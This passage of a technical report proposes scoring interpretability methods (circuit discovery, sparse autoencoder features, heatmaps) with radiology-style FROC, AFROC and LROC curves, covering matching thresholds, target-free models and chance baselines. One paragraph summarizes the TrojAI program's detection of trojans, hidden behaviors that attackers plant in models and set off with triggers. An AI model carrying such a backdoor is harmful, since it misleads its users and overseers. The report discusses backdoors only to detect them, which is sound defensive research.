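The term 1(score ≥ ζ) equals 1 when the case passes the threshold and 0 otherwise. If the utility is 1 within the acceptance radius and 0 outside it, U(ζ) is the height of the LROC curve.

The area under the curve can be estimated as an observer's average score over many pairs of images. Only one image in each pair contains a target, and the observer says which one it is and where the target lies. A wrong choice of image scores zero, and a right choice scores the utility of the reported location.

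But someone still has to choose the utility function. Suppose method P marks 60% of targets, always 5 pixels from the center, and method Q marks 80% of them, always 40 pixels away. All other cases score zero. The table gives the height of each method's curve at the lowest score threshold.

| Scoring rule | Method P | Method Q |
|---|---|---|
| Hit if within 20 pixels | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Hit if within 50 pixels | 0.60 | 0.80 |
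| Utility falls steadily from 1 to 0 at 50 pixels | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| Utility falls steadily from 1 to 0 at 200 pixels | 0.59 | 0.64 |

A gradual utility function prevents tiny changes in distance from having large effects, but the winner still depends on how quickly the utility falls. Clarkson advises basing the function on how valuable a good estimate is. This is close to Chakraborty's clinical approach, except that researchers must assign a numerical value to every possible error.

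The choice can change which location a method should report. Clarkson derived the best possible observer for any given utility function. If only a nearly exact answer has value, that observer should report the most probable location. If the penalty grows with the square of the distance, it should report the average of the possible locations, weighted by their probabilities. When two spots are equally likely, that average lies halfway between them, where there may be nothing. A squared penalty would be a poor choice for a surgeon who needs to know which spot to operate on.

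### The FDA's scoring criteria

The US Food and Drug Administration, or FDA, issued guidance in 2022 for companies that want to sell software that marks possible abnormalities in medical images. The guidance is not binding. It lists five common scoring criteria:

1. Whether the center of the mark lies inside the reference region.
2. The distance between the center of the mark and the center of the reference region.
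3. That distance divided by the maximum width of the reference region.
4. The area shared by the mark and the reference region, divided by the area of the mark.
5. The IoU of the mark and the reference region.

For three-dimensional images, the criteria use volumes instead of areas. The list includes no cutoffs, and the criteria can give sharply different results. For example, one of the 5 cm circles from Li and colleagues' test could be centered exactly on a round cancer 14.8 mm across or 15 mm away from it.

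| Criterion | Exactly centered | 15 mm away |
|---|---|---|
| Center inside the cancer | yes | no |
| Distance between centers | 0 mm | 15 mm |
| Distance divided by the cancer's width | 0 | 1.01 |
| Shared area divided by the circle's area | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| IoU | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The first three criteria distinguish a perfectly placed circle from a poorly placed one, but the last two give both the same low score, because both circles contain the whole cancer and are more than 11 times its area. An IoU threshold of 0.5 would reject every circle this program could draw around such a cancer, however well it was placed.

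The FDA therefore asks companies to choose a scoring process that fits the kind of abnormality, the intended use of the software and the claims they make about it. They should justify the process scientifically and have it "fixed prior to initiating your evaluation".

### Fixed procedures and individual judgment

Chakraborty's advice seems to conflict with this. *The FROC paradigm and visual search* recommends against a rigid definition of closeness and, for ambiguous marks, suggests asking a radiologist who has not taken part in the study.

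A rigid limit will sometimes reject a mark that any doctor would accept, or accept one that clearly refers to something else. But if researchers can decide what counts after seeing the results, they can choose the criterion that favors their own method. The same marks from Li and colleagues' program could have given a sensitivity of 26% or 53%, depending on the criterion. A judge who knows which program made a mark may also favor one program over another.

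The two approaches are compatible if researchers decide in advance how they will make judgments. The FDA accepts scoring by human readers, but asks the company to report how many readers it used, their qualifications and experience, the instructions and criteria they received, and how it resolved disagreements. Hiding the source of each mark from the readers would remove another possible bias.

Human judgment is most practical when few marks are ambiguous. Researchers could set two limits before the study, accept every mark inside the smaller one, reject every mark outside the larger one, and send only the marks in between to an independent reader. With limits of 0.5° and 1°, the mammographers' data would leave 11 of 113 marks to judge. The final number of hits would be between 60 and 71, and publishing both figures would show readers how much depended on those judgments. Judging individual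 marks would be much harder if a program produced thousands of ambiguous ones, and a written rule may then be the only practical option.

Fixing a criterion in advance prevents researchers from tuning it to their results, but the criterion can still be a bad one. A company could choose Li and colleagues' loosest rule before running any tests and still count accidental marks as detections. The FDA therefore also asks for a scientific justification, and a distribution of distances like the one Haygood and colleagues measured is a good way to provide it. Researchers can measure this distribution on a separate set of images, so that they don't use the same marks to choose the radius and report performance.

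## Applying these curves to circuits, features and heatmaps

No published study of circuits or sparse autoencoders appears to have used an FROC, AFROC or LROC curve. Researchers such as Conmy and colleagues, who do draw curves for circuits, use ordinary ROC curves over a fixed list of edges. Applying the radiological curves to the inside of a model is therefore a proposal. Heatmaps are the easiest case, because medical researchers already score them with these curves.

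### What each term becomes

| Radiology | Circuits | Learned features | Heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case | One model and task | One model, or one set of synthetic activations | One input |
| Target | A planted component or edge | A planted direction | A region known to hold the evidence |
| Mark | A component or edge that the method reports | A learned direction | A separate region or peak |
| Score | The estimated effect on the output | A measure that the researcher chooses | The highest attribution in the region |
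| Hit | The same component or edge | A high enough cosine similarity | A small enough distance or large enough overlap |
| Target-free case | A model without the mechanism | A model without the directions | An input without the evidence |

Choosing a score takes the most thought for learned features, because an autoencoder does not rank its latents by confidence. A researcher could use how much worse the reconstruction gets without a latent, or how closely the latent's direction matches across training runs. These two scores could produce quite different curves, because a latent for a rare feature may matter little to the reconstruction but reappear in every run.

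### Models without the mechanism

Researchers can measure how often a radiologist raises a false alarm by including healthy patients, but most recovery tests include no equivalent cases in which the mechanism is absent. GPT-2 small can do the IOI task, all 16 main InterpBench models contain a circuit, and heatmap studies usually choose photographs because they show the object. These tests can show that a method finds an existing mechanism, but not whether it would also report a mechanism where there is none.

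Every trained model contains some mechanisms, so a model can be target-free only with respect to a particular one. Suppose the target is the step in IOI that detects a repeated name. A good target-free model would have the same architecture and read the same sentences, but would be trained on a task that does not need that step, such as outputting the first name in the sentence. A network with random weights would be easier to make, but it would differ from the other models in so many ways that it would prove little if a method reported no target in it.

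Cheng and colleagues chose their target-free patients on this principle. Of the 206, 185 had no lesions according to their radiology reports, but their doctors had ordered the full four-stage liver scan, which is usually reserved for suspected lesions. The other 21 had only treated tumors. These scans test software for false alarms more strictly than scans of randomly chosen healthy people would.

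*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a precedent for treating whole models as cases. In this US intelligence research program, teams built detectors for trojans, which are hidden behaviors that an attacker plants in a model and sets off with a trigger. Evaluators trained some models with trojans and some without, and each detector estimated the probability that a given model contained one. The evaluators first scored these estimates by cross-entropy, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Teams then spent much of their time adjusting their probabilities to avoid those penalties, so the program switched to the area under an ordinary ROC curve.

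That curve has the weakness that radiologists noticed, because a detector gets full credit for flagging a trojaned model even if it reacted to something unrelated to the trojan. Requiring the detector to report the trigger, or the part of the model that responds to it, would turn the test into an LROC study.

The program also found that models without planted trojans can develop similar weaknesses. For example, a classifier might learn to associate cows with grass, and an attacker could exploit that shortcut much like a planted trigger. A target-free label means only that nobody planted the mechanism, so researchers would need to check separately that the model had not learned it anyway, perhaps by testing whether the model can do the task.

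*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) uses a substitute that is easier to produce. It labels each latent with the next token most overrepresented when the latent fires, and accepts the label if that token is more than four times as common as usual. The same test rejected all 16 directions that should mean nothing, such as random directions and scrambled copies of learned ones.

These null directions came from trained models with many real features. The result shows that the test can reject an empty candidate, but a search through a model without the concept would test thousands of latents, with many more chances to accept one by luck. Rejecting the nulls also gave little information about the accepted latents. When the study removed strongly enriched latents from the model, only 45% of those it could evaluate had the specific effect on predictions that their labels implied,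 compared with 0.5% of matched controls.

If target-free models are scarce, researchers can use the weighted AFROC1 curve, as *Empirical plots from FROC data* recommends.

### Turning a heatmap into separate marks

Mahé, Bannier and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Detection of Post-Stroke Brain Abnormalities*, tested software that generates a healthy version of a stroke patient's brain scan and subtracts it from the real one. The difference is a heatmap of possible abnormalities. Two experts examined one slice from each of 66 patients and clicked on every abnormality, and the team merged clicks less than five pixels apart. The researchers then converted each heatmap into marks:

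1. Keep the pixels above a binarization threshold.
2. Treat each connected group of remaining pixels as one mark.
3. Use the highest pixel value in the group as its score.
4. Count a hit if the group contains an expert's click or lies within five pixels of one.

Five pixels is 5 mm on these scans. The summary score is the average share of targets found at 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 false marks per slice. The table compares a version trained on healthy people with one trained on lesion-free slices from stroke patients.

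| Training data | Target | Threshold 0.036 | Threshold 0.1 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy people | Lesions | 0.924 | 0.857 | 0.938 |
| Stroke patients | Lesions | 0.750 | 0.856 | 0.909 |
| Healthy people | Other abnormalities | 0.620 | 0.438 | 0.120 |
| Stroke patients | Other abnormalities | 0.425 | 0.180 | 0.059 |

The binarization threshold is separate from the score threshold that traces the curve. It determines which marks exist and how large they are, so each setting produces its own FROC curve. For lesions, the version trained on healthy people leads by 17 points at a binarization threshold of 0.036 and by almost nothing at 0.1. Publishing only one of these columns would mislead readers about how much the training data matter.

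The other abnormalities, such as shrunken tissue and enlarged ventricles, are much fainter on the heatmaps, with a maximum of 0.16 compared with 0.64 for lesions. A threshold of 0.5 therefore removes most of them before anyone draws a curve. On a classifier's heatmap, a high threshold could similarly remove weak evidence that the classifier uses.

The hit rule sets no upper limit on a region's size, so a region covering half the brain would probably count as a hit. Anyone borrowing the procedure could add a limit like the one Kallergi and colleagues used for mammograms. The researchers also could not have drawn an AFROC curve, because only four slices were normal and they used those to choose the lowest binarization threshold.

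Marking a heatmap's peaks instead of its regions avoids having to binarize it. Cao, Scalzo and colleagues (2019), in *Prostate Cancer Inference via Weakly-supervised Learning*, placed a mark at each local maximum of a heatmap and counted it as a hit if it lay within 5 mm of a lesion. At one false mark per patient, marks from the better of their two kinds of heatmap hit 77.0% of lesions, compared with 33.8% for the other. Their test set had 116 scans with cancer and 116 without, so they could also have plotted an AFROC curve. However, a noisy heatmap has many peaks, and smoothing the map or merging nearby peaks adds a setting to choose.

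*Automated soft tissue lesion detection and segmentation in digital mammography* (2018) counts false marks only on normal mammograms, because those are certain to contain no lesions. The same rule would be useful for circuits, whose references are often incomplete. If a method reports a head in GPT-2 small that the reference doesn't list, the head might still belong to the IOI circuit, but a head reported in a model properly checked to lack the target circuit is almost certainly a mistake.

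Autoencoders often learn several similar latents for one feature, so a study of features also needs a rule for assigning latents to features. The rule could count only the highest-scoring match, as *Gravity Network for end-to-end small lesion detection* (2023) does for lesions, and it should specify whether the extra latents count as false marks or are ignored.

### Two methods on four models

The following invented example shows how the curves can disagree. Models 1 and 2 each contain two planted directions, and models 3 and 4 contain none. Each mark has a score and a cosine similarity with the nearest planted direction, and the matching threshold is 0.70.

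| Model | Planted | Method A: score / cosine | Method B: score / cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | f1, f2 | 0.9 / 0.95 (f1); 0.5 / 0.20 | 0.9 / 0.78 (f1); 0.7 / 0.75 (f2) |
| 2 | f3, f4 | 0.8 / 0.92 (f3) | 0.85 / 0.80 (f3); 0.6 / 0.30 |
| 3 | none | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 4 | none | no marks | no marks |

| Measure | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of targets located | 2/4 = 0.50 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
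| False marks per model | 2/4 = 0.50 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| AFROC area | 5/8 = 0.625 | 6.5/8 = 0.8125 |
| LROC area | 4/4 = 1.0 | 4/4 = 1.0 |

Method B locates one more target, f2, with the same number of false marks. Its FROC curve therefore ends directly above method A's.

The AFROC area compares each of the four targets with each of the two target-free models. Method A's marks on f1 and f3 outscore everything in models 3 and 4, which earns four points. The unmarked targets, f2 and f4, score below the false mark in model 3 and tie with model 4, which has no marks, so they earn half a point each. The total is 5 out of 8. Method B earns two points for f2 instead of half a point, which accounts for the whole difference between the areas.

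The false marks in models 1 and 2 don't affect the AFROC area. If each method had made its false mark in model 4 instead, the AFROC areas would have fallen to 0.50 and 0.75, but the number of false marks per model would have stayed the same.

The LROC area depends only on the highest-scoring mark in each model, and a model counts as correct if that mark hits either of its targets. Unmarked models get the lowest possible score. Both methods' top marks in models 1 and 2 are correct and outscore anything in models 3 and 4, so both areas are perfect. Method B gets no credit for f2 because it already succeeded on model 1 with f1.

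Which result matters depends on how the researcher will use the marks. A researcher who will investigate only the strongest candidate in each model has no reason to prefer either method, but one who wants a complete list should prefer method B at this matching threshold. A stricter threshold might change that preference, because all of method B's matches are looser than method A's.

### An existing benchmark as an FROC study

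Yin and colleagues published the number of false and missed edges for each of the 16 main InterpBench models. These counts are enough to place each method at one point on an FROC plot.

| Method | False edges per model | Share of the 53 true edges found | Models with any false edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.85 | 0.33 | 7 of 16 |
| EAP-IG | 0.54 | 0.50 | 4 of 16 |
| CircuitLasso, linear | 0.44 | 0.43 | 2 of 16 |

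EAP does worse than EAP-IG and CircuitLasso on every measure. EAP-IG finds more true edges than CircuitLasso but also returns more false ones, so a single point for each method cannot show which is better. Full curves would show how many true edges EAP-IG finds when limited to 0.44 false edges per model, but drawing them would require the score of every edge.

The false edges are also unevenly distributed, which the average doesn't show. Five of CircuitLasso's seven are in one model, and 14 of the 16 models have none. A model with eight true edges counts four times as much toward the share of true edges found as a model with two. The weighted AFROC curve gives every model equal weight, which changes the shares only slightly, to 0.30, 0.49 and 0.40.

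### Scores from different models

All these curves apply one score threshold to every case, so a score of 0.9 should mean roughly the same thing in each model. Effects measured as logit differences may not meet this condition, because the size of the logits varies between models and tasks.

Dividing each model's scores by its highest score is a poor solution because it gives the strongest false mark in a target-free model a score of 1. In the example above, the AFROC areas would fall to 0.50 for method A and 0.56 for method B, and both LROC areas would fall to 0.75, because the rescaled scores would no longer show that both methods' marks in model 3 were weak. Heatmaps rescaled to run from 0 to 1 have the same problem, since even an image without the object then has a peak of 1.

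A safer approach might be to compare each score with the scores the method produces on scrambled prompts in the same model. A component would then score highly only if its effect was much larger than the method's usual noise.

### Heads have no natural distance

An acceptance radius requires a measure of distance, which exists for pixels and directions but not for attention heads. A head's number within its layer is arbitrary, and any two heads in different layers are one connection apart because each head's output feeds into every later layer. Researchers can still draw all the curves for heads using exact matching, but they can't vary the radius.

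Matches could be based on shared function instead of closeness. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) measures how far each IOI head's effect depends on interactions with other components, and finds that heads in the same functional group give consistent results. It also warns that other models and tasks may not divide as neatly into functional groups. Matching by function also risks circularity if researchers use the same kind of experiment to define the groups and to find the heads.

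Another option is to use cosine similarity to compare what two heads write into the residual stream over many prompts. This would supply a matching threshold, but heads can write similar vectors for different reasons. Researchers would first have to test the measure on models in which they know what each head does.

### Methods that score every component

A radiologist marks only a few spots on an image, whereas many circuit methods score every component. The random baseline in *MIB* (2025) does too, assigning each edge a number between −1 and 1. If every score counts as a mark, every target-free model contains thousands of false marks, and the AFROC area depends on the highest-scoring of them.

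Suppose a true edge outscores 99.9% of wrong edges, giving an area of 0.999 under an ordinary ROC curve. A target-free model the size of GPT-2 small has about 32,900 edges. If their scores resemble those of other wrong edges, about 33 of them will outscore the true edge. The AFROC area will then be close to zero, because the true edge will almost never outscore the highest-scoring edge in the target-free model.

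Whether that is too harsh depends on the claim. It is fair for a method meant to show whether a model contains the mechanism at all. A researcher who already knows that the model can do the task and wants a shortlist of edges to test might find 33 false edges out of 32,900 quite acceptable, and the FROC curve would show that count directly.

Methods that score everything therefore need a cutoff below which a score does not count as a mark. Researchers could set it on a separate group of target-free models, for example at a level that scores exceed in only one model in 20. Mahé and colleagues similarly used normal slices to choose their lowest binarization threshold. Methods that always return a fixed number of components, such as the top 15, can use such a cutoff only if they are allowed to return fewer.

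### Mechanisms that are spread out

Brain shrinkage does not have a location in the way that a lesion usually does. In the stroke study, the experts clicked on the most prominent point of each abnormality. Mahé and colleagues acknowledge that this may understate the software's performance on subtle abnormalities, because a mark on a different part of the same abnormality could count as false.

A mechanism that uses many heads raises the same problem. Researchers can treat each head as a target and weight the heads so that each circuit's weights add up to 1. A circuit with 26 heads then has no more influence on the score than one with three. Or they can treat the whole circuit as one target and count it as found only if a method finds a certain share of its heads, much as Kallergi and colleagues required at least three calcifications from a cluster. A method that found 10 of the 26 IOI heads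 would score 0.38 under the weighted rule. It would score 1 under an all-or-nothing rule that required a third of the heads and 0 under one that required half.

Heads that work mainly through other heads can also get misleadingly low scores. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* reports that the four induction heads in IOI act almost entirely through interactions. Ranking heads by indirect effect would leave all four out of the top 26 when prompts are altered by a common token-swapping method, but one of them ranks second with the prompts from the original IOI study. A poor curve could therefore reflect the choice of prompts as much as the interpretability method.

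### One model is one case

Confidence intervals for these curves come from resampling cases. A circuit study of GPT-2 small has only one case, even though it has thousands of edges. Resampling the prompts would show how much the result depends on the prompts, but not how well the method would do on another model. Heatmap studies can have many cases, because each input can count as one as long as the claim concerns only the classifier under test.

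Even in the four-model example, the evidence for method B is very thin. If we resample the two models with targets, one draw in four will pick model 2 twice, and method B's advantage will disappear because the methods are equally good on that model. Many target-free models are needed too. If a method made no marks in 30 of them, its true false-alarm rate could still be almost 10% at the 95% confidence limit.

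Fine-tuning copies of one model produces more cases with little compute, but the copies are not fully independent. Reese and colleagues note that such copies probably have similar weights, and that comparing them with the clean original made trojans much easier to detect. Evaluators in that program trained models from scratch when they could, but this was too expensive for large language models. Studies that use fine-tuned copies should keep all copies of one original together when resampling.

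### When a precision-recall curve is enough

For a fixed matching criterion, any point on an FROC curve can be converted to precision:

precision = LLF × L / (LLF × L + NLF × N),

where L is the number of targets, N is the number of cases, and each target counts as at most one hit. In the example, method A has a precision of 2/4, or 0.50, and method B has a precision of 3/5, or 0.60. Since LLF is the same as recall, a precision-recall curve contains the same information as an FROC curve, provided that the paper states L and N.

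A precision-recall curve is therefore enough when every model contains the mechanism, matches are exact, and the main question is how much of the reported list is correct. Most current circuit tests meet these conditions, including any test of edges in a single language model, so converting them to FROC curves would mostly change the label on one axis.

Models without targets are the main reason to use a measure other than precision and recall. Recall is undefined for such a model, and pooled precision depends on how many of them the researcher includes. In the example, adding duplicates of models 3 and 4 would lower method B's precision from 0.60 to 0.50 but leave its AFROC area unchanged.

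Average precision over models also depends on how empty circuits are counted. CircuitLasso returned no edges for three of the 16 InterpBench models, and Yin and colleagues' table gives it a precision of zero on each. These zeros lower its average precision to 0.71, well below EAP-IG's 0.85. Pooling the edges from all the models gives a precision of 0.76 for CircuitLasso and 0.75 for EAP-IG. An FROC plot avoids the problem because an empty circuit adds missed edges but no false ones. Papers that average precision should state how they count empty circuits.

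## Varying the matching threshold and comparing with chance

Studies of learned features have used cosine thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, and radiologists can defend several acceptance radii for the same nodules. When no single criterion is clearly right, researchers can recompute their scores under each reasonable one and check whether the conclusion changes. They can also calculate what random marks would score, since a high score means little if random marks would do almost as well.

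### A procedure for testing sensitivity

1. Before running the test, list every criterion that a critic could reasonably defend. For learned features, this might be a range of cosine thresholds, signed and unsigned matching, and two assignment rules. For circuits, it might be several units, with and without MLPs.
2. Give a reason for both ends of each range. With signed cosines, for example, a latent can match two features at right angles to each other unless the threshold is above 0.71. The precision of the reference limits how high the threshold can sensibly go.
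3. Run each method once, and save every mark with its score and its similarity to each reference location.
4. Recompute every score under every criterion, and do the same for random marks.
5. Resample the cases many times. Use the same draw for all methods and all criteria, and recompute everything for each draw.
6. Report the criteria at which two methods change places or a method stops beating chance, and how often the resamples agree.

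Only the third step requires running the methods, so adding criteria takes very little extra work. If the researchers publish the saved marks, readers can apply their own criteria.

The fifth step depends on resampling the right unit. Bal calculated intervals from 10,000 resamples of the matched pairs within one autoencoder, and acknowledged that these intervals leave out differences between training runs, which were very large in that audit. A claim about a type of autoencoder therefore requires resampling whole training runs.

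### Two methods across the range of thresholds

The invented example with four models and two methods used a cosine threshold of 0.70, and method B did better. The table shows the results for the same marks at stricter thresholds, with method A's result first in each cell.

| Threshold | Share of targets located | False marks per model | AFROC area | LROC area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.50 / 0.75 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.625 / 0.8125 | 1.0 / 1.0 |
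| 0.76 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.75 | 0.625 / 0.625 | 1.0 / 1.0 |
| 0.79 | 0.50 / 0.25 | 0.50 / 1.00 | 0.625 / 0.4375 | 1.0 / 0.5 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 / 0.00 | 0.50 / 1.25 | 0.625 / 0.25 | 1.0 / 0.0 |
| 0.93 | 0.25 / 0.00 | 0.75 / 1.25 | 0.4375 / 0.25 | 0.5 / 0.0 |

Method B's three matches have cosines of 0.75, 0.78 and 0.80, so it loses them as the threshold rises. By a threshold of 0.90, it locates nothing, and all five of its marks are false. Method A's two matches have cosines of 0.92 and 0.95, so its scores stay the same up to 0.92.

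At 0.76, the AFROC areas are equal even though method B makes more false marks. Its mark on f2 now counts as false, but that mark is in model 1, which contains planted directions. The AFROC curve takes its false marks only from models 3 and 4, so method B loses credit for f2 but gets no further penalty. Both methods now locate two of the four targets.

An FROC plot does show the difference, because method B's curve ends further to the right than method A's, at the same height. The AFROC1 curve, which uses the highest false mark from every model, also shows it. At 0.76, the area under the AFROC1 curve is 0.625 for method A and 0.5625 for method B.

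The resampling results also depend on the threshold. At 0.70, as before, method B's lead disappears in one draw in four. At 0.90, method A leads in every possible draw, because it locates one of the two directions in each model and method B locates none. This is still weak evidence, because resampling two models with targets can produce only three different combinations.

### Full curves, averages and specification curves

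A full curve plots the score against the matching threshold. The score can change only where the threshold passes a mark's similarity, so researchers can calculate the curve exactly instead of choosing a grid of thresholds. In the example, method B has the larger AFROC area at thresholds up to 0.75, the two methods tie from 0.75 to 0.78, and method A leads from 0.78 to 0.95. Above 0.95, neither method locates anything.

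An average reduces this curve to one number. COCO, a widely used benchmark for object detection, averages precision over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. This rewards accurately placed boxes, because a tight match counts at more thresholds than a loose one. COCO also reports precision at 0.50 and 0.75 separately, which helps readers see whether a detector does well only under the loose criterion.

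The average still depends on the range, however. These are the average AFROC areas for the example, using steps of 0.05:

| Range of thresholds | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| 0.70 to 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.47 |

Both ranges are plausible, and a different method wins under each. An average can be a fair way to rank dozens of detectors when everyone knew the rules in advance, but the full curve is more informative for comparing two methods.

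Some choices, such as signed or unsigned matching, have no natural order. Social scientists handle such choices with a specification curve. They run the analysis with every combination of defensible choices, sort the results from lowest to highest, and mark under each result the choices that produced it. Readers can then see whether, for example, all the unfavorable results come from one assignment rule.

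Counting the combinations that favor each method is a poor way to choose between them, because the count depends on which thresholds were tested. The table above gives ten comparisons by area, five for AFROC and five for LROC. Method A leads in six, method B leads in one, and three are ties. But four of the five thresholds are above 0.75, where method B has begun to lose matches. Adding thresholds of 0.60, 0.65 and 0.72 would give method B three more wins without any new evidence.

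A better test treats the whole curve as one result. Researchers can randomly swap the two methods' labels within each model, recompute the curve, and check how often a curve from swapped labels favors one method as strongly as the real curve does. With four models, there are only 16 ways to assign the labels, which is too few for a convincing test.

### Chance rates for heads and edges

For exact matching, the chance rate is simple. If a method picks n of N candidates at random and the reference contains R of them, the expected number of hits is

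nR / N.

Picking 15 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads at random would therefore find 15 × 15 / 144, or 1.56, of 15 reference heads on average. The probability of exactly k hits is

P(k) = C(R, k) × C(N − R, n − k) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

Comparing with chance changes the interpretation of the IOI recovery scores that Seth and colleagues published. ACDC found two of the 15 heads, and random picks would find at least two 48% of the time. IBCircuit found five, which random picks would match about 1% of the time. EAP found nine, which random picks would match less than once in a million tries. CD-T found none, but that is hardly evidence that it avoids the right heads, because it returned only three heads, and three random heads would all miss 72% of the time.

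Even ACDC's two hits may be weak evidence of how well its search works. It returned all twelve heads in layer 10, so it would have included any reference heads in that layer.

The chance rate also depends on the unit:

| What counts as a hit | Accepted candidates | Share of random marks that hit |
|---|---|---|
| A head on the 15-head list | 15 of 144 | 10% |
| A head in the original IOI circuit | 26 of 144 | 18% |
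| An edge in the IOI reference | 1,041 of 32,923 | 3% |
| Any head in a layer with an IOI head | 132 of 144 | 92% |

A precision of 0.20 would be close to chance for the original list of heads but about six times the chance rate for edges.

Circuits from two runs will also overlap somewhat by chance. Seth and colleagues ran EAP-IG on different samples of the same task and measured how similar the resulting circuits were. For IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, the average Jaccard overlap was 0.83. But each circuit kept 371 of the model's 528 components, and two random sets of that size would have an overlap of about 0.54. The circuits are clearly more alike than random ones, but 0.83 should be compared with 0.54 rather than with zero. The toolkit already compares each circuit's task performance with that of random circuits of the same size, and those random circuits could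 also provide a baseline for overlap.

### Chance rates for peaks and directions

For a heatmap peak, the chance rate is the share of the image that counts as a hit. In a photograph 224 pixels across, a random peak would land inside a 20-pixel square 0.8% of the time. With the pointing game's tolerance of 15 pixels, this rises to 4.6%. With ten random peaks, at least one would hit 8% of the time without the tolerance and 38% of the time with it. For photographs, a fixed mark at the center is often a harder baseline to beat than a random peak.

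For feature directions, suppose a planted direction is fixed and another direction is drawn at random in d dimensions. The probability that their unsigned cosine similarity is at least t is

p(t) = ∫ₜ¹ (1 − x²)^((d − 3)/2) dx / ∫₀¹ (1 − x²)^((d − 3)/2) dx.

An autoencoder with m latents has m chances to match the feature. If their directions are random and independent, the probability that at least one matches is

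1 − (1 − p(t))ᵐ.

Bal's audit used 128 latents in 8 dimensions, with unsigned matching. It did not include a chance rate, so the figures below were calculated for this report.

| Threshold | One random direction matches | At least one of 128 matches | The same with signed matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.96% | 71% | 46% |
| 0.90 | 0.094% | 11% | 6% |
| 0.95 | 0.009% | 1% | 0.6% |

Bal used a threshold of 0.90, at which random directions would recover about 11% of the features. The lowest average recovery rates in the original runs were 11%, for the TopK autoencoder that kept 13 latents, and 15%, for the L1 autoencoder with the weakest penalty. Neither clearly did better than a random dictionary. The best setting recovered all 22 features. At a threshold of 0.80, random directions would have recovered about 16 of the 22, making the test nearly useless.

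The comparison with chance is limited because learned directions are not independent random draws, and an autoencoder that puts many latents close together could do worse than chance. The small model also stored some features as opposite directions. Unsigned matching finds or misses both features in such a pair together, so the number of chance hits would vary more than for unrelated features. Researchers can avoid assumptions about the features by drawing many random dictionaries, comparing each with the actual planted directions, and recording the spread of the scores.

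Chance matches quickly become rarer as the number of dimensions grows. In 16 dimensions, the same 128 random directions would match a feature at 0.80 only 1.5% of the time. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* calculates that the probability of any of an autoencoder's 73,728 random latents having a cosine of 0.8 with a given direction in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B is below 10⁻³¹⁵.

Chance matches are therefore mainly a problem in small synthetic tests, unless the directions in a large model lie in only a few of its dimensions. For example, two random directions in the same plane have a signed cosine of at least 0.7 about a quarter of the time, however many dimensions the model has.

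### Two published threshold sweeps

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (June 2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues studied how often a learned feature reappears when training starts from a different random seed. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on activations from GPT-2, took one as the anchor, and looked for each of its features in the other 95. They counted a feature as reappearing in another autoencoder if some latent there had a signed cosine of at least 0.7 with it. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the others and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

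They then varied the cosine threshold for several types of autoencoder. As the threshold rose, every type's stable share fell and its unstable share rose. At every threshold, the older ReLU design was the most stable, followed by JumpReLU (which learns a separate activation threshold for each latent), while TopK and BatchTopK were the least stable and almost identical.

The falling stable share is not a discovery, since a stricter threshold can only remove matches. The constant order is the useful result, because it means that the comparison does not depend on choosing 0.7. It could still depend on something else, as some of the results at 0.7 show:

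| Autoencoder | Latents active per token | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 29 | 62.4% | 4.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 32 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 52.3% | 9.7% |

JumpReLU leads TopK by about 10 points when roughly 60 latents are active, but by only half a point when about 30 are. A specification curve would show this change only if it varied the number of active latents as well as the cosine threshold.

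Gerasimov and colleagues also replaced the best-match assignment rule with the one-to-one Hungarian algorithm. The two sets of matched features had an overlap of 0.978, so double counting had little effect here.

The most useful control was an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. Over a wide range of thresholds, autoencoders trained on the real model had many stable features, while those trained on the random model had very few. This comparison is much more demanding than one with random directions, because both sets of autoencoders went through the same training. Scoring the accuracy of automatic latent descriptions would not have reliably separated the two models, since latents from the random model could also score highly.

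The second sweep, from October 2026, concerns autoencoders of different sizes. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) propose that models build their representations from a fixed set of basic features, and that larger autoencoders recover more of them, starting with the most common. If so, many features in a small autoencoder should also appear in all larger ones. They tested this using autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector.

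Peng and colleagues found that 72.6% of the directions in the 4,096-latent autoencoder for Google's Gemini embedding model had a match in every larger autoencoder at a cosine threshold of 0.7. For Nvidia's Nemotron model, the share was 69.4%. Matching latents by when they fired instead of by direction lowered the shares to 59.7% for Gemini and 66.4% for Nemotron. They repeated both tests at thresholds of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8.

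The range from 0.5 to 0.8 suits a comparison between autoencoders, but it stops below the thresholds of 0.90 and 0.95 that other researchers have required for planted features. In Plascencia's experiment, the share of recovered features fell to about an eighth when the threshold rose from 0.90 to 0.95, so a result that holds throughout the lower range could still change above it.

Peng and colleagues used two assignment rules. Maximum matching finds the largest set of one-to-one pairs. Exclusive matching counts a pair only if neither member has another partner above the threshold. Loosening the threshold never reduces the number of maximum matches between two autoencoders, but it can reduce the number of exclusive matches.

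The earlier example shows why. The cosine was 0.96 between feature B and latent P, 0.94 between feature A and latent P, and 0.90 between feature B and latent Q.

| Threshold | Maximum matches | Exclusive matches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.93 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.89 | 2 | 0 |

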